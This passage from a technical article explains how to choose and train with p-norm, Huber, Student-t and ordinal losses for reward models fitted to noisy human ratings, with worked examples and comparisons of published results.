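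The likelihood barely changes with p once p is large. *Bayesian reference analysis for exponential power regression models* notes that it would take an extremely large dataset to tell p = 10 from p = 10.1. The paper gives p a prior distribution instead of relying on the likelihood alone. In simulations with 30 to 100 observations, its priors gave smaller errors in p than a flat prior between 1 and 10. The posterior median was usually a better estimate than the posterior mode, except when p was close to 1. For a reward model, an estimate of 8 or 12 is best read simply as a sign of noise with very light tails.

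Even a precise estimate of p isn't always the best exponent for training. In the earlier mixture of careful and erratic Gaussian raters, maximum likelihood would converge to p ≈ 0.95 with unlimited data, whereas the most efficient unweighted loss has p ≈ 1.35. The two exponents agree only when the noise is generalized Gaussian.

### Which residuals to use

Classical regression has few coefficients and many observations, so the residuals resemble the errors. They are still slightly too small, so normalp corrects the scale by dividing by n − q instead of n, where q is the number of coefficients, plus 1 if p is estimated. A reward model built from a language model may have billions of parameters and only thousands of ratings, which would make n − q negative and the correction unusable.

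Memorisation also distorts the shape of the residual distribution, not just its scale. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the network has memorised 80% of its training ratings, leaving residuals with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 20% keep their full noise. The excess kurtosis of the pooled training residuals is then 10.9, and the exact kurtosis method would give p ≈ 0.6 for noise whose true shape parameter is 2. Further training on the loss for that p would worsen the distortion, since a small p favours fitting some ratings exactly at the expense of the rest.

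Computing residuals on held-out ratings avoids this problem. A developer can divide the responses into five groups, train on four, compute residuals on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. All the ratings of a response must stay in the same group, or the network could learn the response's score from another person's rating of it. This takes five training runs for each p, so a developer may prefer a single held-out set or a smaller network for this step.

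Held-out residuals include the reward model's own error, which can hide heavy tails in the raters' noise. If raters have Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the model adds independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.8, the residuals have an excess kurtosis of only 0.39. The exact method would then give p ≈ 1.7, although the raters' noise has p = 1. The estimate should fall as the model improves, so it is worth repeating with a better model before choosing a loss. Model error can also make the raters' noise look heavier-tailed than it is, if the error is much larger for some kinds of response than for others.

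Differences between repeated ratings of the same item exclude the reward model's error. Taking differences halves the excess kurtosis of independent rating errors, so a developer can double the excess kurtosis of the differences and convert the result into p by the exact method. Doubling also doubles the sampling error, however. With 1,000 pairs of Gaussian ratings, the standard error of the doubled estimate is still 0.31, about the same as the excess kurtosis of noise with p = 1.75. A few hundred repeats can therefore help check whether held-out residuals are badly misleading, but they can't reliably distinguish p = 1.75 from p = 2.

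## Training a neural reward model with a p-norm loss

Replacing squared error with a p-norm loss takes one line of code, but optimiser settings that worked at p = 2 may fail at another value because the loss curves differently. When p is above 2, the loss is almost flat near zero and curves sharply at large residuals. When p is below 2, it curves most sharply near zero.

### A training procedure

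A developer who has chosen p can train the reward model as follows:

1. Standardise the ratings by subtracting their overall mean and dividing by their overall standard deviation.
2. Train with squared error until the error on held-out ratings stops falling, and record s, the root-mean-square held-out residual.
3. Switch to the chosen p, using a version of the loss that is smooth near zero.
4. Retune the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
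5. Track how much of the gradient comes from the largest residuals.

Standardising the ratings prevents huge updates at the start of training. A reward model's new output layer usually starts with scores near zero, so if the ratings average 4 out of 5, the first residuals are also about 4. A residual of 4 gives a gradient of magnitude 256 at p = 4, compared with 8 at p = 2. After standardising, a typical residual is about 1, and the gradients are about 4 and 2.

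Normalisation may matter more than the exponent. In *Norm-in-Norm Loss with Faster Convergence and Better Performance for Image Quality Assessment*, Li, Jiang and Jiang (2020) trained networks to predict average human ratings of photographs. Within each training batch, they centred the predictions and the ratings, divided each set by its own norm, and applied a p-norm loss to the differences. On KonIQ-10k, a dataset of about 10,000 images, networks trained this way reached a given accuracy about ten times faster than those trained with absolute or squared error, and were more accurate at the end of training. The researchers credit the speed mainly to the normalisation.

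However, Li and colleagues rescale the predictions in every batch, so their method is not maximum likelihood under generalized Gaussian noise. Adding a constant to all the predictions or doubling them leaves the loss unchanged, so they had to fit a straight line afterwards to recover scores on the original scale. The targets were also averages over many raters, and the errors in those averages are a poor guide to the noise in one person's rating.

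For step 3, a convenient loss is

(s²/p) Σ ((eᵢ² + c²)/s²)^(p/2),

where c is a small constant that rounds off the loss near zero. At p = 2 this is half the squared error plus a constant. The factors of s make a residual of size s pull about equally hard at every p, so the learning rate from step 2 is a reasonable place to start. They don't change the best fit unless training adds a penalty. Adam, a widely used optimiser, largely cancels constant factors in the loss anyway, but gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update's gradient, does not.

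The choice of c affects which learning rates are stable. At a residual of zero, the curvature of this loss is (c/s)^(p−2), compared with 1 for half the squared error. If c is a tenth of s, the curvature is 3.2 at p = 1.5 and 10 at p = 1. If c is a thousandth of s, the curvature is 1,000 at p = 1, and a learning rate that was stable under squared error may make the updates jump back and forth across the minimum. A tenth of s is a sensible first value for c. Halving c and training again shows whether the smoothing affects the scores.

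IMSL's regression routine follows a similar sequence. It begins with least squares and, for p up to 1.25, solves a series of smoothed problems, dividing the smoothing constant by 100 each time. With a neural network, the starting point can change the result, so training is worth repeating from several random initialisations.

### Which ratings drive the updates

Suppose a batch contains 95 ordinary ratings with residuals of 0.2 and five mistaken ones with residuals of 3. The table shows what share of the total pull comes from the five mistakes, first at that point and then after further training has reduced the ordinary residuals to 0.05. (It ignores smoothing.)

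| p | Ordinary residuals of 0.2 | Ordinary residuals of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 29% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 99.99% |

Under squared error, mistaken ratings supply a growing share of the gradient as the network learns to fit the other ratings. A developer who sees a few ratings supplying most of the gradient should read them before training further. A lower p will help if they are mistakes, but if they are accurate ratings of an unusual kind of response, the network may need more examples of that kind.

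A low p delays the memorisation of mistaken ratings but doesn't prevent it. A large network can learn the exact wording of a response that someone rated 1 by accident and give it a score of 1. The residual is then zero, which minimises the loss for that rating at any p. Even at p = 1, once the ordinary residuals are well below the smoothing constant c, smoothing shrinks their gradients and the mistaken ratings start to dominate the updates.

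When a network memorises its training ratings, training loss usually keeps falling while error on held-out ratings rises. A more direct check is to replace 1% of the training ratings with random ones and track their residuals. If these shrink almost to zero, the network is memorising noise. Stopping earlier or training fewer layers can help. Collecting several ratings of each response can also help, because the network predicts one score per response and can't match both a 1 and a 4.

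### Iteratively reweighted least squares

There is a simpler method if the developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear output layer on its features. It uses the identity

|e|^p = |e|^(p−2) × e².

If the factor |e|^(p−2) were a fixed weight, minimising the sum would be a weighted least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly. Iteratively reweighted least squares therefore alternates between computing the weights from the current residuals and solving the weighted problem to get new residuals.

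Take the earlier response with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1, and let the model consist of a single score. At p = 1.5, each weight is one over the square root of the absolute residual. The mean, 3.6, leaves residuals of 0.4 for the three 4s, 1.4 for the 5 and −2.6 for the 1, so the weights are 1.58, 0.85 and 0.62. The new score is the weighted mean,

(3 × 1.58 × 4 + 0.85 × 5 + 0.62 × 1) / (3 × 1.58 + 0.85 + 0.62) = 3.84.

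| Round | Score | Weight of each 4 | Weight of the 5 | Weight of the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.60 | 1.58 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 3.84 | 2.47 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 3.90 | 3.24 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The scores approach 3.95, the p = 1.5 summary of these ratings, and each later round removes a little over half of the remaining error. *A Globally Convergent Method for lp Problems* (Li, 1993) explains why. Each round moves the solution p − 1 times as far as Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump almost exactly to the minimum once it is close. A round therefore multiplies the remaining error by about 2 − p, or about half at p = 1.5.

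The method therefore converges slowly when p is near 1. On random problems with 100 observations and 50 coefficients, it took 6 rounds at p = 1.9, 17 at p = 1.5 and 32 at p = 1.3. In another test, it had not converged after 50 rounds at any p from 1 to 1.1. A line search, which chooses how far to move in each round, reduced the number of rounds to 9 at p = 1.5 and 14 at p = 1.3.

The factor 2 − p also explains why the method fails for large p. At p = 4 it equals −2, so each round overshoots the minimum and roughly doubles the error. For the five ratings above, the score that minimizes the loss is 3.09, but the method goes from 3.60 to 2.01, then 4.27, then 1.24. Newton's method would take only a third of the first step, which gives 3.07.

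Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019), in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*, report that basic iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) is reliable in practice for p between 1.5 and 3 but often diverges once p reaches 3.5. Their version adds a small amount to every weight and uses a line search, and they prove that it converges for every p of at least 2. It took at most 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer for a matrix of 1,000 rows and 850 columns, even at p = 50.

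| p | What is known about convergence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | A version with a shrinking floor on residuals converges from a start close to the solution, if most residuals at the solution are exactly zero |
| 1 | The same version converges from any start, under similar conditions |
| Between 1 and 2 | The basic method converges if no residual is exactly zero, but slowly near 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | The basic method converges from a start close enough to the solution |
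| 3 and above | The basic method often diverges, but the version with padded weights and a line search converges |

*Improved ℓp Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares* (Ene, Nguyen and Vladu, 2025) gives a reweighting algorithm for every p above 1. The algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than the 2019 algorithm and was faster in the paper's experiments.

These guarantees apply only to the output layer, and they matter only if there are many more ratings than features. A layer with 4,096 features can usually fit 4,000 ratings exactly, which makes every residual zero and the choice of p irrelevant. A penalty on large coefficients fixes this and is easy to include in each weighted problem.

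### Where training fails

For p above 2, small residuals have almost no effect on training. At p = 4, a residual of 0.1 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.004, compared with 0.2 at p = 2. *Fast Algorithms for ℓp-Regression* (Adil, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) notes that methods using only the gradient perform poorly for this reason. It also points out that the loss is too flat near zero and too steep far from it to satisfy the curvature bounds that standard convergence proofs rely on. At p = 4, the curvature is 900 times as large at a residual of 3 as at 0.1, so a learning rate that is safe for the larger residual is extremely slow for the smaller one.

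With a large p, the loss can jump suddenly early in training and then plateau for a long time. The plateau is less severe with human ratings than with precise physical measurements, because disagreement between raters keeps many residuals far from zero.

For p below 2, the weights in reweighted least squares grow without bound as residuals approach zero. At p = 1, a rating with a residual of 0.001 gets 1,000 times the weight of one with a residual of 1. The system may then become nearly singular, or the fit may stay close to a few ratings. The standard remedy is to treat every residual below some floor as equal to the floor.

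Peng, Kümmerle and Vidal (2022), in *Global Linear and Local Superlinear Convergence of IRLS for Non-Smooth Robust Regression*, compared ways of setting the floor. A fixed floor gives only an approximate solution, which may be accurate enough at p = 1. Below 1, even a tiny fixed floor can fail, so their method shrinks the floor as the fit improves. In a test with 1,000 observations, 200 corrupted and 800 free of error, the method typically reached the solution at p = 1 in about 30 rounds from a least-squares start. Human ratings are never as clean as those 800 observations, so neither this result nor the proofs behind it show how the method would perform on them.

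In gradient-based training of a network with p between 1 and 2, the gradient from each rating shrinks to zero as its residual does, so it doesn't explode. At p = 1 without smoothing, the gradient stays the same size until the residual changes sign, so predictions may jitter around a rating until the learning rate falls. Below p = 1, the gradient grows without bound as the residual approaches zero.

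When p is below 1, the starting point also matters. For the response rated 1, 4 and 5 in the derivation of the loss, reweighted least squares at p = 0.5 goes to 4 if it starts from the mean, 3.33, but to 1 if it starts from 1.5. Large differences in scores between training runs are a sign of this problem. Lowering p in stages, for example from 2 to 1.5 to 1 to 0.7, gives each stage a better starting point but doesn't guarantee the best minimum.

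### A learned shape in reinforcement learning

No published work appears to fit p to the ratings behind a reward model. Recent papers vary the spread of the noise instead. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a network that outputs a Gaussian mean and standard deviation for each response, much like the one in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) analyses uniform noise (p = ∞) and then Gaussian noise (p = 2), but the noise is in the reward model's scores, and the paper doesn't estimate a shape from data.

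The closest test in deep learning comes from another branch of reinforcement learning, where a network called a critic estimates the total future reward from each situation. After every step, the training algorithm compares the critic's previous estimate with the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the new situation. The difference is called the temporal-difference error. Methods that model uncertainty in these errors often assume the errors are Gaussian. One group of researchers instead gave the critic an extra output that predicts p for each input.

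They fixed the scale α at 1, so p determines the spread of the errors as well as their tails. The variance is then 0.5 at p = 2, 2 at p = 1 and 120 at p = 0.5. If the errors were exactly Gaussian with a variance of 2, the best-fitting p would be about 0.98, which would make them look like Laplace noise (p = 1).

The loss in their code differs from the likelihood in another important way. With α = 1, the negative log-likelihood of an error δ is, up to a constant,

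|δ|^p − log p + log Γ(1/p).

The researchers replaced |δ|^p with p|δ| for numerical stability, and they acknowledge that this is a different objective. For a given p, the new loss is absolute error multiplied by p, so the experiments never tested a p-norm loss with an exponent other than 1.

The learned p also reveals little about the tails of the errors, so the fact that it stayed below 2 is only weak evidence that they are heavy. Without the extra weights described below, the p that minimises the average of this loss depends only on the mean absolute error, whatever the shape of the errors. It is 1 when that mean is 0.42, 0.5 when it is 3.7, and never more than 2.17. The plots of the errors are better evidence, although pooling errors from many situations can produce heavy tails even when the noise in each situation is Gaussian.

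The researchers tested the loss with two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, on simulated robots and simpler control tasks. They added random forces to two of the simpler tasks (balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill) and wind to a third (landing a spacecraft). Each agent had five critics, and the loss gave more weight to those that predicted a larger p. Another term, with a coefficient of 0.1, gave less weight to situations where the critics' errors varied widely.

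With SAC, learning curves improved over the Gaussian versions on several robots, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, but results on others were mixed. PPO also improved on some tasks, with smaller or mixed differences on the rest. Without the added disturbances, the differences were smaller and mixed. With DQN, an algorithm that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, weighting by p did slightly worse than using no weights. Predicting α as well as p slowed learning, most clearly on a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers don't report how many random seeds they used, so it is hard to tell modest gains from chance.

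Even a clear success with temporal-difference errors would not carry over directly to ratings. A temporal-difference error contains the critic's mistakes at two points in time, and its target changes as the critic learns. The error has no fixed upper limit, and its distribution changes as the agent explores. A rating stays fixed during training, takes one of a few values, and comes from a person whose habits may affect hundreds of other ratings.

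### One p or one for each response

A reward model could also predict a separate p for each response, but estimating a single p to within about 0.1 takes thousands of ratings, and most responses have only a few. The network would therefore have to infer the shape of the noise from similar responses while also learning their scores.

Learning p also requires the full negative log-likelihood rather than the p-norm loss alone. If the network also predicts a separate α for each response, this loss falls without bound as α approaches zero at any perfectly predicted rating, and a flexible network can predict many ratings perfectly. A lower bound on α prevents this, though the network may then push α down to that bound wherever it has memorised the ratings.

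Letting the network predict a separate p for each response also causes a problem when raters disagree. Suppose two responses both receive ratings of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1. If the network predicts p = 2 for one and p = 1 for the other, the scores that minimize the loss are 3.6 and 4, even though people rated the responses identically. With a single fixed p, the reward model summarizes the ratings of every response in the same way. If some responses attract noisier ratings, the network can predict a separate α for each response, again with a lower limit, while p stays fixed.

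## Other remedies for ratings that are not Gaussian

Changing p adjusts how strongly outlying ratings affect a score, but developers can address several problems with ratings more directly. They can discard suspect ratings and keep squared error, switch to another robust loss, predict the probability of each rating on the scale, or estimate how noisy each rater or response is. Some of these remedies, like lowering p, also change what the score represents.

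### Filtering the ratings and keeping squared error

Filtering assumes that most raters report something close to one true score and that anyone whose rating is far from theirs has made a mistake. The reward model then learns the mean of the remaining ratings by minimizing squared error.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, give a detailed example. Three to five annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers processed the comparisons in four steps:

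1. Keep the three most similar judgments of each pair.
2. Drop the pair if those three span more than two points. This removed 10% of the pairs.
3. Average the three judgments and round to a whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is 0, as it was for 22% of the pairs.

For example, removing −3 from judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leaves −1, 2 and 3. These still span four points, so the pair is discarded. The procedure left 7,118 pairs.

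The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared disagreement to the amount expected by chance. Agreement on the comparisons rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the last. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings, which the squared-error models were trained on, was 0.791 after similar processing.

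The filter selects for agreement, so higher agreement doesn't show that the remaining judgments are more accurate. If five people flip coins to choose between −3 and 3, their expected kappa is 0. But for each pair, at least three of the five answers must match, so the filter keeps three identical answers and kappa rises to 1.

The average of the three closest ratings is itself a robust estimator, so a model trained with squared error on filtered ratings no longer estimates the mean of all the raters' opinions. In the earlier example, five people rated response A 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1, and response B 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The filter gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 3, although B has the higher mean. The filtered average can also be further from the mean than the median is. Ratings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a mean of 2.6 and a median of 2, but the closest three average 1.33.

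If the outlying ratings were sincere, filtering them out deletes real disagreement. Dropping whole items makes this worse, because the reward model never trains on the responses people disagree about most but must still score similar ones later. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) note in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* that standard outlier detection can also discard an entire category of ratings, such as every 1 or every 5. It is safer to filter on evidence other than disagreement, such as a rater's inconsistent answers to repeated items.

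### How squared error compares with Bradley-Terry

Wang and colleagues could test squared error against Bradley-Terry on matched data because the same annotators had rated and compared the same responses. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives the overall RewardBench scores and the scores for two of the four categories that make them up.

| Training method | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
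|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Squared error, ratings of five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

The scaled version multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The margin version requires a larger gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger. Wang and colleagues judged squared error and scaled Bradley-Terry to be about equal. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance moves a score near 93 by about half a point, and the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 means little. Plain Bradley-Terry probably did worse because it ignored how strongly people preferred one response.

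Ratings and comparisons also contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may explain why the model trained on ratings and then on comparisons did best.

A larger comparison seems at first to favour squared error much more strongly. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 language models with up to about 10 billion parameters, using the same two datasets. Squared error beat plain Bradley-Terry for 37 of the 40, by an average of 13 points on RewardBench.

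Ahrabian and colleagues report that the gap was much smaller for stronger models and suggest that it could disappear at 70 billion parameters, in line with the earlier result. Their figures don't clearly support this. The two strong models they name, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, have gaps of 10.4 and 15.8 points. The average gap is about 5 points for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 16 points for those with at least 6 billion.

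Failed training runs are a more likely reason for much of the gap. Falcon3-10B scored 85.9 with squared error but only 57.7 with Bradley-Terry, not far above guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues observed more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry. The squared-error models also trained for two passes through the data instead of one, and the researchers used comparisons to choose how to combine the models' five predicted qualities into one score. The results suggest that squared error is easier to train on a small dataset, but they don't show that rating noise is Gaussian. Neither study compared different values of p.

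### Huber and Student-t losses

A developer who wants to keep every rating can limit the pull of distant ones with a loss from outside the p-norm family. The Huber loss switches from squared to absolute error at a threshold δ:

- ½e² if |e| ≤ δ
- δ|e| − ½δ² if |e| > δ

Its noise model is Gaussian in the middle, with tails that fall exponentially, as Laplace tails do. The Student-t loss comes from the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution. With ν degrees of freedom and a fixed scale s, it is, up to a constant,

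((ν + 1)/2) × log(1 + e²/(νs²)).

The table compares their pull with that of three p-norm losses. Each row is scaled so that a residual of 1 has a pull of 1.

| Loss | Residual 0.1 | Residual 0.5 | Residual 1 | Residual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.73 |
| p = 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Student-t, ν = 3, s = 1 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |

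At a residual of 3, the gradient of the Huber loss is no larger than that of the p = 1 loss. Near zero, the Huber loss behaves like squared error, so predictions don't jitter around a rating as they can at p = 1. The smoothed p = 1 loss recommended for training neural networks is closely related to the Huber loss and is called the pseudo-Huber loss. Its smoothing constant c plays the same role as δ.

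The Huber loss is best when most errors look Gaussian and a few are very large, whereas a p-norm loss is better when the whole distribution is sharply peaked. The next table shows this for estimating a single score from many ratings. δ is 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, except in the last row, where it is 1.5 standard deviations of the careful raters' noise. The percentages are efficiencies relative to the best loss for each kind of noise, which in the last row is squared error weighted by each rater's variance.

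| Noise | Huber | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 96% | 93% |
| Laplace | 62% | 79% |
| 90% of ratings with standard deviation 0.5, 10% with 2 | 82% | 71% |

The last row is the earlier example of careful and erratic raters, where the best single p reached only 73%. However, the developer has to choose the Huber loss's threshold, δ, and setting it to several times the typical residual makes the loss almost identical to squared error.

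The Student-t loss goes further, because its pull eventually weakens as the residual grows. In the example above, the pull peaks at a residual of 1.73 and falls to 0.84 at a residual of 4, the largest possible on a five-point scale. This protects well against gross errors, but like a p below 1, it can create several local minima. If two people rate a response 1 and 5, the loss is lowest at scores of 2 and 4 and has a local maximum at the midpoint, 3.

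Both losses also move the score away from the mean. With δ = 1, the Huber loss gives response A a score of 4 and response B a score of 3.67, so it reverses their ranking by mean, as p = 1.5 does.

The Huber loss has brought only modest gains in tests on human scores of text. In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) trained a small network to predict such scores from the internal states of a frozen language model. They compared the Huber loss with squared error on five datasets of sentence similarity and translation quality, using four language models and three random seeds.

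| Measure | Squared error | Huber |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with human scores | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| Typical error, as a share of the scale | 13.5% | 13.3% |

The Huber loss improved the ranking of the texts more than the accuracy of the scores. With the two smaller language models, squared error did as well or better on several of the translation datasets. Su and Lease attribute most of their method's success to the network's design, because the network also beat the best competing method when trained with squared error.

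Their threshold may partly explain why the effect was so small. They standardised the human scores and set δ to 1, or one standard deviation. A correlation of about 0.76 implies a typical residual of roughly 0.65 on that scale. If the residuals were Gaussian, only about one in eight would exceed the threshold, and the two losses would treat the rest identically.

Robust losses make a larger difference when someone corrupts the data deliberately. Archimbaud and colleagues added fake users to MovieLens who gave a popular film the lowest rating. The fake ratings numbered 10% to 20% of the film's real ones. With a pseudo-Huber, absolute or truncated absolute loss, their method's predictions for the film barely changed. The predictions of a standard method based on squared error fell further as the number of fake ratings grew. Their method also restricts predictions to whole numbers, so the loss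 may not explain the whole difference. The three robust losses performed about equally well, which suggests that using some robust loss matters more than which one is used.

Recent systems have adopted the Huber loss because human scores are noisy. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang et al., 2026) trains a model to score chains of reasoning from 0 to 1, combining the Huber loss with a penalty for ranking two answers in the wrong order. It uses the Huber loss to resist outlying annotations, but residuals on that scale can't exceed 1, so the threshold must be well below 1 to have any effect. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani et al., 2025) grades translations from 0 to 100 and uses a Huber-like penalty with a threshold of 5 points. The penalty adjusts a reward for reinforcement learning and applies only when the system has ranked two translations correctly, so it isn't a regression loss.

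### Predicting the probability of each rating

Every loss so far treats a rating as a continuous value. An ordinal model instead predicts how likely each possible rating is, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed ratings. The model therefore accounts directly for whole-number steps and the ends of the scale.

The ordered probit model gives rating k the probability

Φ((b(k) − r)/s) − Φ((b(k−1) − r)/s),

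where r is the reward model's score, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and b(k) is the boundary between ratings k and k + 1. The outermost boundaries are minus and plus infinity. The rounded Gaussian described earlier is the special case with boundaries at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If training sets the boundaries instead, the step from 3 to 4 can be worth more than the step from 4 to 5.

The benefit is clearest near the top of the scale. Suppose an outstanding response has a score of 6, with s = 1 and the last boundary at 4.5. The model assigns a 93% probability to a rating of 5, and each additional 5 raises the score slightly. Squared error would treat the score of 6 as one point too high and lower it.

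The drawback is that the score no longer has a natural unit. Adding 1 to every score and boundary changes no probabilities, and neither does doubling the scores, boundaries and noise together. The developer therefore has to fix two of these quantities, such as the first and last boundaries. Archimbaud and colleagues raise the deeper objection that discrete ratings cannot identify the underlying opinions without further assumptions, so comparisons between items may depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Using the same boundaries for every rater also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way.

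White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a different formula to teach simulated robots from human ratings of short video clips. They rescale the predicted reward of a clip to a number R between 0 and 1 and give the rating category with boundaries a and b a probability proportional to

exp(−k(R − a)(R − b)),

where k controls how noisy the ratings are. With five equal categories and k = 30, a clip with R = 0.7 has a 62% chance of the second-highest rating, a 19% chance of each neighbouring rating, and a 0.5% chance of the one below those.

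When the categories have equal widths, this formula gives each one a Gaussian weight based on its distance from R. With k = 30, the standard deviation is about 0.65 of a category. The model therefore keeps a Gaussian shape but assigns probability only to ratings that people can give. The researchers set the boundaries so that the share of clips in each category matches the share that people put there.

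In a study by White and colleagues, 20 people spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons. They produced about 14 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons. On the two tasks with a measurable outcome, robots trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. However, the clips lasted one or two seconds and the participants chose only between good and bad, so the time saved may not carry over to long written answers rated on a five-point scale. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two to eight categories, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues also warn that learning suffers when some categories have far more ratings than others.

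The formula above takes the order of the ratings into account, because it makes distant ratings less likely than near ones. In the example with R = 0.7, an observed rating one step too low has a loss of 1.7, and one two steps too low has a loss of 5.3. A network that predicts five unrelated probabilities ignores the order, so mistaking a 3 for a 4 has the same loss as mistaking it for a 1. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to losses based on category probabilities, but the objection doesn't apply to the formula above.

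Predicting a separate probability for each rating helps when people disagree, because the predicted distribution can have two peaks, such as when ratings are split between 1 and 5. The developer can also switch between the mean and the median without retraining the model. But the model needs more ratings to learn from, because it doesn't assume that nearby ratings have similar probabilities.

The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has this kind of output but learns from comparisons. It predicts a probability for every score and calculates the chance that one response's score exceeds the other's:

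P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(A scores k) × P(B scores below k), summed over k.

A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters. The two also differ in base model and training data, so it is hard to attribute the gap to the ordinal output alone.

The predicted probabilities also don't estimate how people would rate a response, because the paper's analysis shows that training on comparisons pushes preferred responses towards the top score and rejected ones towards the bottom. To anchor the scores, the researchers labelled some responses as good, normal or bad. This changed the average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. A developer who already has ratings can avoid the problem by training the same output layer directly on those ratings.

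### A noise level for each rater or response

When some people rate more erratically than others, the most direct remedy is to estimate how erratic each one is. If rater j has a bias b(j) and Gaussian noise with standard deviation s(j), the loss is

Σ [log s(j) + (y − r − b(j))² / (2s(j)²)],

where y is the rating and r is the reward model's score for the response. A developer can fit this model in stages:

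1. Train with squared error and equal weights.
2. Compute each rater's average residual and standard deviation on held-out ratings.
3. Move these estimates towards the average for all raters, especially for people with few ratings.
4. Subtract each rater's bias, weight each rating by one over its rater's variance, and train again.

Without the third step, someone whose five ratings all happen to match the model's predictions would have an estimated variance near zero and an enormous weight. A simple correction treats each person as if they had 20 extra ratings with the average variance. If that average is 0.625, this rater's estimated variance becomes 20 × 0.625 / 25 = 0.5.

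Weighting works well only if each person has rated enough responses. In the example of careful and erratic raters, weights based on 50 earlier ratings per person would keep about 96% of the efficiency of perfectly known weights. With ten ratings per person and no correction, they would keep about 75%. That is hardly better than the best single p, which doesn't require knowing who gave which rating.

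Weighting by rater also reduces the influence of people with unusual but sincere tastes, because the method treats their large residuals as noise. Repeated ratings of the same item by the same person can distinguish inconsistency from unusual taste.

When the noise depends on the response, the network can use the text to predict a standard deviation, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If all the ratings of a response share one standard deviation, the best score for it is still their mean, so this remedy doesn't change the target the way a lower p does. It does affect which responses the network fits most closely. A response that the network scores inaccurately at first may receive a high predicted standard deviation, which reduces its influence on training and leaves the score inaccurate. Training the scores first and the standard deviations afterwards reduces this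 risk.

A learned noise level helps with unequal noise only if it can vary between raters or responses. Wu and colleagues combine squared error with a loss on rating categories and learn one noise parameter for each loss. The learned parameters balance the two losses, and this generally beat fixed equal weights in their simulations. But all the ratings share the same two parameters, so a careless rater counts as much as a careful one. The ratings were also synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human noise.

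### Matching remedies to departures

These remedies can work together. For instance, a developer can subtract each rater's bias and then apply the Huber loss to what remains.

| Departure | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number steps, or skew and narrow spread near the ends of the scale | Ordinal model | The score loses its natural unit |
| Some raters score everything higher or lower | A bias for each rater | Requires a record of who gave each rating |
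| Some raters are noisier than others | Squared error weighted by rater | Needs dozens of ratings per person and may penalise unusual tastes |
| Some responses attract noisier ratings | A predicted standard deviation for each response | The network may neglect responses it scores badly |
| A few people answer at random | Filtering based on repeated items | Extra ratings, and some sincere raters may fail the test |
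| Occasional large errors among otherwise Gaussian ones | Huber loss with δ near 1.5 standard deviations | The score moves from the mean towards the median |
| Sharply peaked, heavy-tailed noise within each rater's ratings | p between 1 and 2 | The score moves from the mean towards the median |
| Sincere disagreement between groups | A separate probability for each rating | Needs more ratings, and someone must still choose a summary |

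## Training on comparisons instead of ratings

A comparison has no residual, because the person reports only which response is better. But a generalized Gaussian can still describe the noise in that judgment, and p still controls how strongly a surprising answer affects the scores.

### From noise on the difference to a loss

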